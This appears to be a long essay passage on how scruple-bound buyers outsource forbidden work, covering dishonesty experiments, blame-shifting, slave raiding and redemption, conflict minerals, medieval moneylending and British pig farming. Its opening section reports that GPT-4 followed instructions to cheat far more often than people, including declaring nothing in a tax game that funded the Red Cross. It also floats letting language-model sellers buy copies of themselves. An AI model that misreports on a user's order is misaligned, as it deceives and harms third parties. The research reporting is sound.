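### What people ask machines to do

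In their main experiments, Köbis and colleagues studied what principals ask for. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so the most anyone could gain by lying was 25 cents. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways:

| Who reported the rolls | Participants who chose honesty |
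|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A program, following the participant's rule for each number | about 75% |
| A program, trained on examples the participant chose | about 50% |
| A program, with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The researchers assigned people to these conditions at random, so the groups should have been about equally honest to begin with. The gap between 95% and 15% implies that around 80% of participants would report their own rolls truthfully but turn the dial away from accuracy. They resemble A in the price-list example, who won't lie but will pay for a lie. However, any setting short of full accuracy counted as cheating, so some of them may have wanted only a little dishonesty.

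Far fewer people cheated when they had to write a rule that stated the false numbers. Many people apparently have scruples about explicitly ordering a lie, but not about giving a vague order that will probably lead to one. A supplier that accepts vague orders may therefore win customers from one that asks them exactly what they want.

Köbis and colleagues then had participants write instructions in ordinary language, for a person and for a language model. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those meant for people and those meant for machines. Human agents were much less likely to comply with instructions to cheat, even though refusing meant giving up a bonus. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research,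 reports that 42% of human agents complied when told to cheat as much as possible, compared with 93% for the language model GPT-4.

The researchers repeated this with a tax game, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. Agents who received instructions to declare nothing behaved as follows:

| | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
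|---|---|---|---|
| Human agents | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 4% | 61% |

GPT-4 refused outright and declared everything as often as people did. Many people cheated a little and stopped, but GPT-4 rarely did, so it complied fully more often. A client who wants the whole job done would do better with GPT-4.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Developers can also change these rates. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating more than any other safeguard the researchers tried, while general reminders about fairness reduced it much less in the newer models.

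Outsourcing also requires people to want to delegate. When participants could choose whether to use the program, only about half did, and the share was no higher for the dial than for explicit rules. After doing the task both ways, 74% said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. The tasks were short and the stakes small, so demand for delegation could be much higher when the work is tedious or the gain is large.

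### Who gets the blame

A buyer may also outsource a wrong because others will punish the seller instead. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested this with groups of four dividing 20 points. A fair division gave everyone 5. An unfair one gave players A and B 9 each and the other two 1 each. A could choose a division or leave the choice to B, who could not refuse. One of the other two could then give up a point to take away up to seven points from the rest of the group.

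When the division was unfair, the average punishments were:

| How the unfair division came about | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated and B chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A could not choose it directly, so A delegated and B chose it | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| A delegated to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating was A's most profitable option, although only 40% of the Bs who got to choose in the main version chose the unfair division. When punishment was possible, 56% of As delegated, compared with 17% when it was not. In a version with ten rounds, people delegated more often as they gained experience, but the punishments showed no trend, and onlookers did not learn to blame the person who had delegated.

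The third row is closest to the case of a constrained agent, because A cannot make the unfair choice but can delegate it to someone who will. In that version, 78% of As delegated. After punishment, an unfair choice by B left A about 2.6 points and B about 1.25 points better off than if A had chosen the fair division, so B's share of their joint gain was around a third. In the main version, where B took more of the blame, B's share was only about 6%.

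Blame-shifting thus makes outsourcing more attractive, but it also takes wealth from the seller, so the seller grows more slowly relative to the buyer. Unlike B, a real seller could charge for taking the blame. Bartling and Fischbacher mention a consulting firm, the McShane Group, that advertised interim executives who would make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leaders started "untainted". Sellers who care little about their reputation can charge less for this service, and should get more of the business.

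Sellers may take the blame even when they had no real choice. Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that people punished an intermediary who could choose only between two unfair outcomes. They also punished the person who had delegated the choice less severely than someone who chose an unfair outcome directly. However, delegating to a die protected A less than delegating to another person did, perhaps because there was nobody else to blame. Delegating to software might also protect the buyer less, if onlookers regard software more like a die than like a person.

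### Buyers who pay more to avoid harm

In the experiments so far, clients mostly had something to gain from an unscrupulous agent. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling and Weber (2013) gave buyers a choice between a harmful product and a harmless one, each worth 50 to a buyer. The harmful product cost nothing to make but took 60 from someone outside the market, while the harmless one cost 10 to make. Each market had six sellers and five buyers and ran for 24 rounds.

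The harmless product made up 44% of purchases, whereas buyers would have bought only the harmful one if everyone had cared only about money. This share barely changed after the first few rounds. Buyers also paid more for the harmless product. With eight sellers instead of six, prices fell and the harmless product's share rose to 54%, although this increase was not statistically significant.

Buyers stayed fairly responsible even when they had to find out for themselves which products were harmful. The share of harmless purchases fell only to about 40%. Buyers checked the information 73% of the time when it was free and 42% of the time when it cost one point. Those who didn't check mostly ended up with harmful products.

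These results show that markets do not simply reward wrongdoing, but the harmless product was still less profitable to sell. In the last six rounds, buyers paid 4.8 more for it, which covered less than half of its extra cost, so its sellers made 5.2 less on each sale. If the harmful product sold for 20, a seller of the harmless product would have to make 35% more sales to earn as much. In such a market, buyers' willingness to pay more could slow the growth of unscrupulous sellers, but they could still grow faster than the others. Stronger competition could do more by pushing the harmful product's price down to its cost of zero, which would leave its sellers no profits to fund their growth.

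Unlike A, the buyers who paid extra objected to the harm itself, even though a seller had caused it. The experiment shows that many people care about harm done on their behalf, at least when they can avoid it for a few points. It does not show how they would act if no harmless version existed.

The share of people who care varies with place and circumstances. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) added markets in China to the published version of their study, and the harmful product was more common there than in Switzerland. In another laboratory market, Bartling, Valero and Weber found that giving buyers more income raised the share of responsible purchases. If trade makes constrained agents richer, they might become choosier about their suppliers. Public discussion may also help, according to a 2024 study reported by idw, a German science news service.

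A buyer with good intentions can still end up paying for harm it didn't ask for. Szymczak (2026) let principals set targets and wages for agents whose actions affected a third party, under contracts that nobody could enforce. The principals set ethically restrained targets, but on average the agents took money from the third party.

### Does competition make people behave worse?

Suppliers might also lose their scruples because they have to compete. A well-known 2013 experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech seemed to show a similar effect, as more participants gave up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. In *Does market interaction erode moral values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir got the same result but attributed it to repeated play, because in extra treatments people also became less moral over repeated rounds without a market.

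That explanation offers little reassurance about the long run, since people outsource repeatedly too. But Bartling and Weber's buyers behaved about as responsibly after 24 rounds as after six, so repetition does not always weaken scruples.

Because results seemed to depend so much on the design of the experiment, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked independent research teams to design their own experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They ran 45 of these designs with 18,123 randomly assigned participants. Each design compared a competing group with a non-competing one, but the teams decided what counted as competition and moral behaviour.

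On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral. The effect was −0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.147 to −0.022), which means that a randomly chosen non-competing participant would have behaved more morally than a randomly chosen competing one about 52% of the time.

The results also varied between designs by more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect has a standard deviation of about 0.185 across designs, more than twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition improves behaviour in roughly a third of designs. Eight of the 45 designs gave at least suggestive evidence of harm, and two gave evidence of a benefit. Any single experiment, including those in this section, is therefore a weak basis for a general claim.

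Competition could favour the unscrupulous even if its average effect on individuals' moral behaviour were reliably shown to be near zero. Huber and colleagues measured how competition changes people, but selection can change who does the work without changing anybody. If moral behaviour follows a bell curve and each client hires the least scrupulous of three candidates, the people hired will be about 0.85 standard deviations less moral than the average candidate, ten times the effect that Huber and colleagues found. Clients would have to want the least scrupulous candidate and be able to tell the candidates apart, as they did in Köbis and colleagues' supplementary study.

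### An experiment that would test the whole mechanism

Agents who were hired more often earned more money, but none of these experiments let agents reinvest their earnings or increase in number. The results therefore show who gets hired, but not who would end up with most of the wealth.

Experimenters could give each participant an account with some capital and bar some participants, chosen at random, from filing false reports. Random assignment matters because people with real scruples may also differ from others in thrift or skill. In every round, participants would meet at random, and one who was barred from filing false reports could pay one who was allowed to, at a price they negotiated. Everyone would then decide how much of their earnings to take home and how much to add to their capital, which would determine how much business they could do in the next round.

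The growth model gives predictions to test. Suppose the growth gap is 5% per round and σ, the scope for trade, is 20%. If the two sides split the surplus equally and reinvested everything, the unconstrained share of wealth after 24 rounds would be roughly:

| Share at the start | With trade | Without trade |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 27% |
| 90% | 84% | 97% |

Trade should therefore help agents without moral constraints when they start as a minority and hold them back when they start as a large majority. To test this, the experiment must include a comparison group that cannot trade.

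Participants would probably not split the surplus equally or reinvest everything, so the experimenters should record prices and savings and use them to recalculate the model's predictions. They could also vary the number of sellers and let some buyers spend their gains only on themselves. In that last condition, the model predicts that the unconstrained share will keep rising, even from 90%.

A second version could drop the artificial ban and sort participants by whether they had lied in an earlier task. This would show whether people with real scruples pay others to lie at all, and whether they start lying themselves after several rounds of doing so. A third version could use language models as sellers and let profitable ones buy extra copies of themselves, which would allow hundreds of generations instead of 24 rounds.

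## Payments to violent suppliers: slave raiding, slave redemption and conflict minerals

Unlike suppliers in the hiring experiments, suppliers in the three trades below could use their fees to grow stronger, because outsiders paid them in guns or in money that could buy guns. West African raiders and merchants sold captives to European ships in the eighteenth century. Christian groups began paying to free captives in Sudan in 1995. Armed groups in eastern Congo tax minerals that end up in electronics. All three trades involve violence, which the growth model left out. Only the buyers in Sudan clearly objected to what their suppliers did.

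### Guns for captives in West Africa

According to the *gun–slave hypothesis*, the guns that Europeans traded for captives helped raiders take more captives, whom they sold for more guns. Britain's Royal African Company shipped about 2,600 firearms a year to Africa in the early 1680s. The historian Joseph Inikori estimated that by the end of the eighteenth century Britain was sending 150,000 to 200,000 a year, and Europe as a whole 300,000 to 400,000. David Eltis and Lawrence Jennings put the European total lower, at about 200,000 a year in the 1780s, still ten times as many as a century earlier.

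Exports of captives grew over the same period, but this is weak evidence that guns helped raiders, since a growing trade needs more of whatever it uses as payment. Whatley (2017), in *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade*, used timing to distinguish the two explanations. If guns were only a means of payment, shipments of arms and purchases of captives should rise in the same year. If guns helped raiders, more captives should follow later, because raids and the march to the coast take time.

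Whatley compared three yearly series for 1699 to 1807: the value of British goods traded for captives, the number of captives British ships bought, and the value of British gunpowder sent to Africa. He used gunpowder as a stand-in for guns, which customs officers did not record separately and which are useless without powder. He then estimated the long-run relationship between the three series. When powder was 10% above its usual level, exports of captives grew by about 1.5 percentage points more the next year. A rise in exports of captives also brought in more powder for two or three years.

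Whatley writes that 1% more gunpowder had a combined effect of 50% more captives over five years. The 50% looks like a slip for 0.5%, which is about what his chart shows and is close to the 0.36% to 0.40% from his simpler regressions. At those rates, doubling the gunpowder would be associated with roughly a third more captives, which is still a large effect for a trade that carried off millions of people.

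The evidence for the first half of the cycle is fragile. The estimate just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and it comes that close only after Whatley gives more weight to gunpowder in years when British ships dominated their main ports. He also repeated the test with 17 other goods to check that harmless imports had no such effect, but four of them did. One was wrought iron, which may include guns. The others were glass, miscellaneous manufactures and a group of textiles, and the results for glass and manufactures were statistically stronger than the result for gunpowder. With 17 tests, one or two such results could easily arise by chance, but three are harder to explain that way.

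Whatley's other approach compares years when British powder mills had more and less spare capacity. When European wars ended, the mills had spare capacity and a product that spoiled in storage, so they sold it cheaply for Africa. The comparison gives a similar estimate: 0.18% to 0.19% more captives a year after a 1% rise in powder. But spare capacity is a rather weak predictor of powder shipments, and peace also revived the slave trade itself. Whatley partly addresses the second problem by holding the total value of trade goods constant.

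Many historians doubt the link for other reasons. John Thornton argued that African states wanted guns because they were building larger armies, for their own complicated reasons, and that European weapons did not provoke more warfare. Philip Curtin thought many captives were by-products of wars fought for political ends. David Northrup pointed out that the region behind the Bight of Biafra, in what is now south-eastern Nigeria, had no state armies, and thought people there used most of their guns for hunting, self-defence and funerals. Whatley answers with later research on the Aro, a trading network that used force to expand in that region from about 1740, when slave exports from there began to rise sharply.

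These historians dispute why people were enslaved, but the effect of the payments also matters here. Even if Curtin is right, and a king goes to war over an insult and sells his prisoners afterwards, taking payment in muskets leaves him stronger in his next war than a neighbour who sold nobody. Guns and powder made up about a fifth of the goods that British traders paid at the end of the century, so sellers took a substantial part of their revenue in weapons.

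According to the economic historians Henry Gemery and Jan Hogendorn, a society that stayed out of the trade still needed muskets to defend itself and exports to get them. Captives were the only export in great demand, so it had to raid or be raided. The most dramatic winner on the Gold Coast was Asante, which broke away from the state of Denkyira in 1701 after getting firearms and cutting off Denkyira's supply. By 1750 it claimed most of what is now Ghana, and it banned the sale of arms to the peoples north of it. This is about the closest the history comes to showing one type of agent gaining share. But Asante also sold gold, and we can't observe how far it would have expanded if European ships had never come.

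The case shows how payments can fund violent suppliers, but it is weak evidence about outsourcing by constrained agents, because most buyers had no scruples about enslavement. At most, some could tell themselves that the captives came from just wars, a legitimate ground for slavery under the prevailing philosophy of natural rights.

Some of the traders who supplied the guns were under a moral constraint, because the Catholic Church forbade selling firearms to non-Christians. The rule probably lost Catholic traders few sales while the only muskets available worked badly in the tropics. Then Dutch Protestants began selling guns in large numbers, and the English followed. The Portuguese, afraid of losing business, soon did the same. In the growth model, constrained sellers might be driven out by their rivals' growth, but these sellers gave up the constraint first.

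### Buying freedom in Sudan

During Sudan's civil war of 1983 to 2005, militias allied with the government raided villages in the south, killed men, stole cattle and took women and children north as slaves. Christian Solidarity International (CSI), a Swiss-based charity, began paying for the release of captives in 1995. Christianity Today reported in 1999 that CSI had freed nearly 8,000 people, paying about $100 for each until 1997 and about $50 after that. ReliefWeb noted that $50 was the local price of two goats. In December 1999, CSI announced that it had freed 5,514 people in a single week, bringing its total to 20,961, according to The Alabama Baptist's *Group buys slaves, sets free*. At $50 each, those releases cost about $276,000.

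CSI counted more than 80,000 captives bought back by 2005, which comes to about $4 million at $50 a person. The Irish Times reported that CSI paid Arab middlemen, who bought the captives from their masters, so the money did not go directly to raiders.

Unlike A in the price-list example, the redeemers objected to enslavement no matter who did it, and they paid to undo it. Freeing a stranger adds nothing to the donor's capital, so in the growth model the donor's gain counts as consumption, which is the case where purchases help sellers most.

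**Supply and demand.** In *Some Simple Analytics of Slave Redemption* (in *Buying Freedom*, edited by Kwame Anthony Appiah and Martin Bunzl, 2007), Dean Karlan and Alan Krueger argue that redeemers add to the demand for captives and so raise the price. Fewer people then buy slaves to keep, which reduces the number held in slavery, but raiders have more reason to capture people, so more are captured. Rogers and Swinnerton (2004) restate the argument in *Slave Redemption When it Takes Time to Redeem Slaves*, written for the same book.

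Captures therefore increase whenever raiders respond to the price at all. Suppose that each $1 rise leads raiders to take s more captives and leads slaveholders to buy d fewer. Then each person redeemed causes

s / (s + d)

new captures. If raiders cannot take any more people whatever the price, s is 0 and redemption does no harm. If they can supply any number at the same cost, the price never moves, every person freed is replaced, and slaveholders keep as many people as before.

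The first two columns below come from two examples in a Macmillan economics textbook by Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok. The third column and the last two rows extend their numbers, assuming supply is linear. Before the redeemers arrive, slaveholders buy 1,000 people a year at $15 each.

| | Raiders cannot capture more | Raiders capture more at a higher price | Raiders can supply any number at $15 |
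|---|---|---|---|
| New price | $50 | $30 | $15 |
| People captured | 1,000 | 2,200 | 2,600 |
| People freed | 800 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| People still held | 200 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Redeemers spend | $40,000 | $48,000 | $24,000 |
| Rise in raiders' profits | $35,000 | $24,000 | $0 |

In the middle column, the redeemers free 1,600 people but cause 1,200 captures, so they reduce the number held by only 400. The bottom row matters more for long-run shares, and it shows that raiders profit most when redemption helps captives most. This happens when raiders cannot expand, and they then make about 88 cents of extra profit for each dollar the redeemers spend. When raiders can expand easily, they spend the money on more raids and end up no richer. So a redeemer could free people without causing any extra captures this year and still pay for the rifles used in next year's war. Cowen and Tabarrok make a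 version of this point, observing that slave raiders in Sudan were also fighting for the government and that guns bought with ransom money can be used to kill as well as enslave.

**When finding a buyer takes time.** Rogers and Swinnerton changed only the assumption that raiders sell their captives at once. In their model, a raider has some chance of finding a buyer each month. If the chance is one in twelve, he waits a year on average. Redeemers shorten the wait, and a quicker sale is worth more to the raider even at the same price, so he captures more people. But captures increase by less than the number of people redeemed, partly because each additional capture costs more than the last, so fewer people end up with slaveholders.

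So in Rogers and Swinnerton's model, a steady price does not show that redemption is harmless. Some people had defended redemption on that ground, since Jok Madut Jok, a scholar who studied slavery in Sudan, reported that the price stayed at about $50 after foreign redeemers arrived. Rogers and Swinnerton also found a drawback to bargaining hard. Jok quoted a CSI redeemer who said he would never pay more than $50, much like the published price limit that might have protected A. But someone who is using a slave's labour may value it at more than the going price and refuse to sell. A redeemer with a strict limit may therefore free only people whom raiders have just captured and want to sell. Paying more could lead slaveholders to sell too, which would make it harder for raiders to find buyers and could even reduce raiding.

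Rogers and Swinnerton thought the risk that redemption would lead to more captures was especially serious in Sudan because so much of the harm came at the start, when raiders killed relatives, burned homes, and beat and raped captives on the journey. They suggested considering alternatives, such as resettling threatened families abroad or paying the raiding groups not to raid.

**The redeemers' reply.** CSI denies that it created demand. Its *30 years of slave liberation in South Sudan* argues that politics, war and religion revived slavery in the 1980s, well before anyone from abroad paid for a release. It also says that the leaders of the raided communities asked for CSI's help and would have stopped supporting redemption if they had seen it lead to more raids. In a 2002 statement, CSI said that since 1998 it had freed more and more people while raids had become rarer, and that a United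 Nations investigator had confirmed the decline. CSI's *What kind of crime is slavery?* also argues that paying slave owners is morally right when no better way exists and the victims' families and leaders want it.

The first argument is strong but incomplete. Militias that raided mainly for cattle, land and the government's favour might have taken the same number of captives at any price, which would put Sudan near the first column of the table. But raiders also profit most in that column. The decline in raids after 1998 is weaker evidence because, as Rogers and Swinnerton point out, several other efforts to stop the raids were under way. Rogers and Swinnerton agree with Jok that no data can settle how redemption affected raiding. Cowen and Tabarrok read the sparse price data as showing an early rise followed by a fall, which would be consistent with raiders learning to supply more captives,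 but they call the data unreliable.

The 2005 peace agreement ended the raids without freeing the people already held in the north. Redemption since then can hardly have caused more raids in the south, though a payment still enriches whoever receives it. CSI, which now says it has freed over 160,000 people, has stopped paying cash and gives slaveholders cattle vaccines instead. Vaccines can't be used as weapons, but they keep herds alive, and herds are the main form of capital in the region. The change may therefore do more to limit violence than to limit the growth of the slaveholders' wealth.

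### Minerals and armed groups

Most mineral buyers are anonymous, and each has little effect on the price. Berman, Couttenier and colleagues (2017), in *This Mine is Mine! How Minerals Fuel Conflicts in Africa*, therefore studied how price changes affect violence. They divided Africa into squares half a degree on each side, about 55 kilometres at the equator, and matched the mining of 14 minerals to records of violence from 1997 to 2010. World prices change mostly for reasons unrelated to fighting at any one African mine, so if violence near mines increases when the price of their mineral rises, the price is probably the cause.

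Berman and colleagues estimate that the long rise in mineral prices might explain up to a quarter of the average level of violence across African countries in those years. This estimate combines at least two effects. Groups may fight over a valuable mine even if it has never earned rebels any money, and income from a mine can pay for fighting elsewhere. Only the second effect resembles a seller who reinvests. Berman and colleagues found some evidence for it, since armed groups' control of mining areas contributed to the spread of violence from local conflicts to wider ones.

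Money can also lead an armed group to settle in one place and take a regular share of what people produce, instead of taking everything and leaving. Economists call such a group a *stationary bandit*. It has a reason to protect the people it taxes, because it will want to tax them again. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra 2020) tested this idea in eastern Congo, using jumps in demand for coltan and gold. Coltan, the ore of a metal used in electronics, is bulky and hard to hide. When demand for it rose, armed groups settled at the mines, set up illegal customs posts and provided protection. Gold is easy to hide, so when demand for it rose, armed groups settled in the villages where miners spent their income, and introduced taxes, mining permits and an administration.

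An armed group's share of the income from a mineral can depend on how bulky the mineral is. The group can tax bulky coltan at the mine, but has to get income from gold later and indirectly.

Sánchez de la Sierra also found that villagers were better off with a stationary bandit if it came from a militia or the Congolese army. Foreign demand strengthened armed groups by giving them an income and a territory, but these villagers also gained in absolute terms. This resembles the bargain in which A grows richer as its share falls, except that villagers facing armed men did not choose it freely. How long the benefit lasts depends on the group's goals, since a group with a tax administration is also better able to fight a war.

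In 2010 the United States tried to stop rebels and the Congolese army from paying fighters with profits from the mineral trade. *How Minerals Fuel Conflicts in Africa* (Berman, Couttenier and colleagues, 2017) explains that Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act made companies disclose whether their products contained conflict minerals. The law did not ban purchases, but it gave manufacturers a reason to avoid the region altogether, so its effect was close to a partial boycott by buyers with a new moral objection.

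In 2017, the economists Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim found that armed groups looted civilians more after the law, and that fighting between militias shifted towards gold-mining areas, where regulation had little effect. The idea of the stationary bandit could explain the looting, since a group that can no longer tax a mine has less reason to keep the miners alive and working, and may take whatever it can carry.

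Armed groups reacted similarly to a different shock. *On the Ends of the State*, by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, examined a number of Congolese villages that armed groups had taxed, administered and protected up to 2009. An international military operation permanently ended the regular taxation, and the same groups then returned to plunder the villages violently. No buyer had withdrawn, so the case cannot show what a boycott does. But it supports the view that the groups' reaction to the American law depended on whether they expected to be able to keep collecting taxes.

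More looting does not mean that the groups grew stronger, since they may have looted out of desperation. An armed group that loses its main income could attack more civilians for two years and have half as many fighters after ten, and a count of attacks in the first years would show only the harm. A group could also grow stronger if it replaces coltan with gold that nobody can trace. Whether refusing to buy generally weakens sellers is a separate subject, but the Congolese evidence shows that it can hurt victims in the short run even if it weakens the seller in the long run.

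### Who bears the loss

In all three cases, a distant buyer paid for something a supplier had obtained by force, and the payment could fund more violence. This endangered the suppliers' neighbours, such as West African villages that did not raid and the Dinka communities of southern Sudan, but the buyers were in little danger. Asante's army was no threat to Liverpool, and Sudanese militias were no threat to donors in Denver or Zurich.

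The growth model left out such neighbours, who get no part of the surplus. In the earlier example, sellers who hold a tenth of the wealth and take half the surplus gain 1.8% a year from trade. If that rate held, their wealth would double relative to that of an equally productive neighbour in about 39 years, even if they never robbed anyone. Giving the buyers more of the surplus would only slow this. The neighbour would avoid falling behind the sellers only if the sellers got none of the surplus, or if it could enter the trade on terms its own rules allow.

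None of this research measures the share of wealth, people or territory that one type of agent holds over the long run. Whatley counted captives, CSI counts the people it has freed, and Berman and colleagues measured violence. A direct test would trace how much land and how many people the raiding states ruled over several generations, and compare this with similar regions that the buyers' ships did not reach.

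## Forbidden work done by outsiders under law: moneylending, pig farming and carbon

The governments that ruled the buyers could not control the armed suppliers in West Africa, Sudan and Congo. In the next three cases, governments could tax sellers, regulate them, charge for their goods at the border, or expel them. These cases help show whether sellers can still turn profits from forbidden work into power when somebody else makes and enforces the law.

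### Moneylending in medieval England

The medieval Church forbade Christians to commit usury, which it defined as lending money and taking back more than the original sum. From 1179 it could excommunicate open usurers, and in 1311 a Church council declared them heretics. But in most of Europe Church law bound only Christians. Jewish lenders followed a different religious law, which restricted interest on loans between Jews but generally allowed it on loans to Christians. They were "unconstrained" only in the sense that this one Church rule did not bind them.

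*The political economy of expulsion* (Koyama, 2010) reports that Christian financiers in England had stopped lending money against bonds by 1200. For the next 50 years, almost all of this lending was done by Jews, who numbered perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 in a population of about four million. Interest rates were high because the ban kept out most competitors and borrowers had few other ways to get through a bad year. The legal maximum was two pence in the pound per week, or 43⅓% a year. A lender who collected that in full and lent it out again would have doubled his money in about two years. Actual returns must have been lower, since some borrowers paid late or not at all. Even so, Aaron of Lincoln, the richest lender, left about £100,000 when he died in 1186, which made him the second richest person in England after the king.

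The crown then built an institution to tax this wealth, the Exchequer of the Jewry. In 1190 attackers massacred the Jews of York, apparently to burn the records of debts the attackers owed them. Richard I's government responded by requiring lenders to register every loan and keep the record in an official chest. Royal officers also helped lenders collect what they were owed. But the king could learn from these records how much each lender owned, and he could demand a *tallage*, a tax whose size and timing he chose. When a lender died, he also took a third of the estate.

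In the 1230s a tallage usually came to about £3,000, and the community had several years to pay it. Henry III, short of money for his wars, demanded £13,333 in 1241 and another £40,000 in 1244. These demands ruined some of the largest lenders. Others called in loans early, or sold them at a deep discount to rich Christians at court, who seized the pledged land, which Jews could not acquire themselves. Courtiers therefore took some of the gain from lending, and smaller Christian landowners bore some of the loss.

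By the 1270s the community could no longer pay much. In 1275 Edward I banned Jewish lending at interest and got a tax on wool exports in return. In 1290 he expelled all the Jews of England, and Parliament granted him a tax of £116,346, the largest single tax that any medieval English king received. Koyama argues that Parliament did not trust Edward to give up taxing Jewish lenders as long as there were any to tax, so only expulsion would persuade it to pay. Other historians put more weight on religious hatred or Edward's piety, and Koyama accepts that these explanations may be partly right. The French king acted similarly in 1306. *Jewish Communities, Conditional Toleration, and Rent-Seeking* (Johnson and Koyama, 2019) recounts how his soldiers and bailiffs surrounded every Jewish home in France on the morning of 22 July.

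A seller can thus earn a large part of the gains from trade and keep little of it. In the growth model's equal-split example, the sellers' share of wealth settled at 75%. Suppose a government takes half of what they gain from trade. If it invests the money on behalf of the constrained, the sellers' share settles at 50%. If it spends the money on wars, as Henry III did, their share settles at about 67%. Nobody can work out what fraction the English crown took, because no data survive on the total amount of lending.

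The lenders' wealth gave them little power to resist the king. Much of it consisted of debts, which were worth only what his officers would enforce. Barons could make the king keep his promises because he needed their soldiers, but Jewish lenders had no such leverage. Their weakness also made the arrangement unstable, because kings could take everything in an emergency and eventually did, destroying a source of income they would have wanted later.

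### Did the ban create the lenders?

In PBS's *The Chosen Few*, an essay about their 2012 book of the same name, the economists Maristella Botticini and Zvi Eckstein argue that Jews moved out of farming because they were unusually literate and the growing cities of the Muslim caliphates needed people who could read. The move began in Mesopotamia in the eighth and ninth centuries, when more than 70% of the world's Jews lived there. Jews could write contracts and keep accounts, which are useful skills for a lender under any religious law. Botticini and Eckstein dispute the usual account, in which Jews left farming much later and became lenders because the Church kept Christians out.

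If Botticini and Eckstein are right, the lenders earned some of their income through skill and would have earned it without the ban. Koyama treats this as compatible with his own account. Literacy can explain why Jews were good at lending, and the ban explains why they had so few competitors in thirteenth-century England. A seller's success is therefore not always evidence of how much the buyer lost because of a scruple.

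The ban also failed to keep Christians out of lending permanently. In 1283 Edward's government set up a debt registry for Christian lenders, and Italian bankers lent to him at rates from about 14% to 140%. By 1289 he owed one Italian firm, the Riccardi of Lucca, £110,000, more than Aaron of Lincoln had left at his death. *Evading the 'Taint of Usury'* (Koyama, 2010) argues that the ban lasted partly because it kept most people out of lending, which let rulers, the Church and a few merchant-bankers share the high profits. A moral rule can therefore survive because some of the people who uphold it profit from the shortage it creates.

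### Sow stalls and imported pork

A *sow stall* is a crate so narrow that a pregnant pig cannot turn around. According to Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament, regulations made in 1994 banned sow stalls and the tethering of sows in Britain from 1 January 1999. British shops could still sell pork from countries that allowed both, so the ban, like A's rule against lying, limited what British farmers could do but not what British people could buy.

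The industry then shrank quickly. The figures below come from a ministerial answer in Hansard (2003); *The English pig industry* (2009), by the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee; *Agriculture in the UK 2025*, by Defra, the British farming ministry; and *Pork market summary 2025*, by AHDB, a farming body funded by a levy on producers.

| | Around the time of the ban | Some years later | 2025 |
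|---|---|---|---|
| All pigs | 8.1 million (1998) | 5.0 million (2003) | 4.7 million |
| Breeding pigs | 780,000 (1999) | 470,000 (2008) | 407,000 |
| Pig meat produced | 1.16 million tonnes (1998) | 0.74 million tonnes (2007) | 0.94 million tonnes |
| Source of the pig meat Britons ate | 84% British (1998) | More than half imported (2008) | Production equal to 61% of consumption |

(The 2025 figure in the last row counts exported meat as part of production, so imports were a little under half of what people ate.)

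The ban was only one of several causes. World pig prices collapsed in 1998, before it took effect, when the herd was at a high point in its usual cycle. Outbreaks of swine fever in 2000 and foot-and-mouth disease in 2001 closed export markets, and a wasting disease spread among pigs afterwards. The minister who gave the 2003 figures also named exchange rates as an influence on farmers' profits, since a strong pound makes imports cheaper. Feed prices rose steeply in 2007, too late to explain most of the decline. Researchers at the University of Exeter found that the industry had already lost more than a third of its capacity between 1998 and 2002.

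Groups also dispute how much the ban added to the cost of a pig. The industry body BPEX put it at 6.4 pence per kilogram and the campaign group Compassion in World Farming at 2 pence, while the animal charity RSPCA thought that running costs did not rise. In 2006 British pork cost 17 pence per kilogram more to produce than Danish pork and 21 pence more than Dutch. Even the industry's figure is less than two fifths of either gap, and the campaigners' figure is about a tenth. British sows also raised fewer piglets. Sweden, whose welfare rules were stricter in many ways, produced pork more cheaply than Britain.

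The one-off cost of new buildings may have done more damage. In 1991 the government expected this to cost the whole industry about £9 million. An independent advisory council later estimated £400 to £700 per sow, or £310 million to £550 million for 780,000 sows. Farmers had to pay just as prices collapsed and shortly before two epidemics. Such bad luck can ruin producers who could have afforded the rule in normal years. The committee concluded that the early ban was a significant reason many farms closed, but nobody has measured how many would have survived without it.

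Foreign farmers sold more pork, but there is no good estimate of how much they profited from the change. Many farms in several countries competed for these sales, so British shops and shoppers probably kept much of the saving. British farmers get a higher price for their pigs, an average of 205 pence per kilogram in 2025 compared with 163 pence in the EU.

A few British retailers required Danish farmers to raise pigs for the British market to British standards, which cost an extra 5 or 6 pence per kilogram. But most imports came without such a guarantee. MPs found that up to 66% of imported pig meat could have come from farms that used methods banned in Britain, according to a January 2009 news report, *Standards fears over pork imports*, preserved by News Sniffer. BPEX (2011) complained that imports had risen steadily since 2002, although retailers had said they supported British farmers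 when the ban came in.

The rule did spread in a weaker form when the EU banned sow stalls from 2013, except in the first four weeks after mating. The Pig Site's *Analysis of UK Pork and Pork Products Import Trade from 2013* (2011) reported that, late in 2011, a considerable proportion of producers in other member states had yet to convert. All of Britain's imported pig meat in 2025 came from the EU, so the partial ban now covers nearly all the pork Britons eat. Other countries have changed less. According to Faunalytics' *Why The U.K. Should Apply Its Animal Protection Standards To Imports*, most of Britain's current and possible future trading partners still allow the stalls at least some of the time. It is unclear how much the British example influenced the EU, since Sweden and other members also had strict rules.

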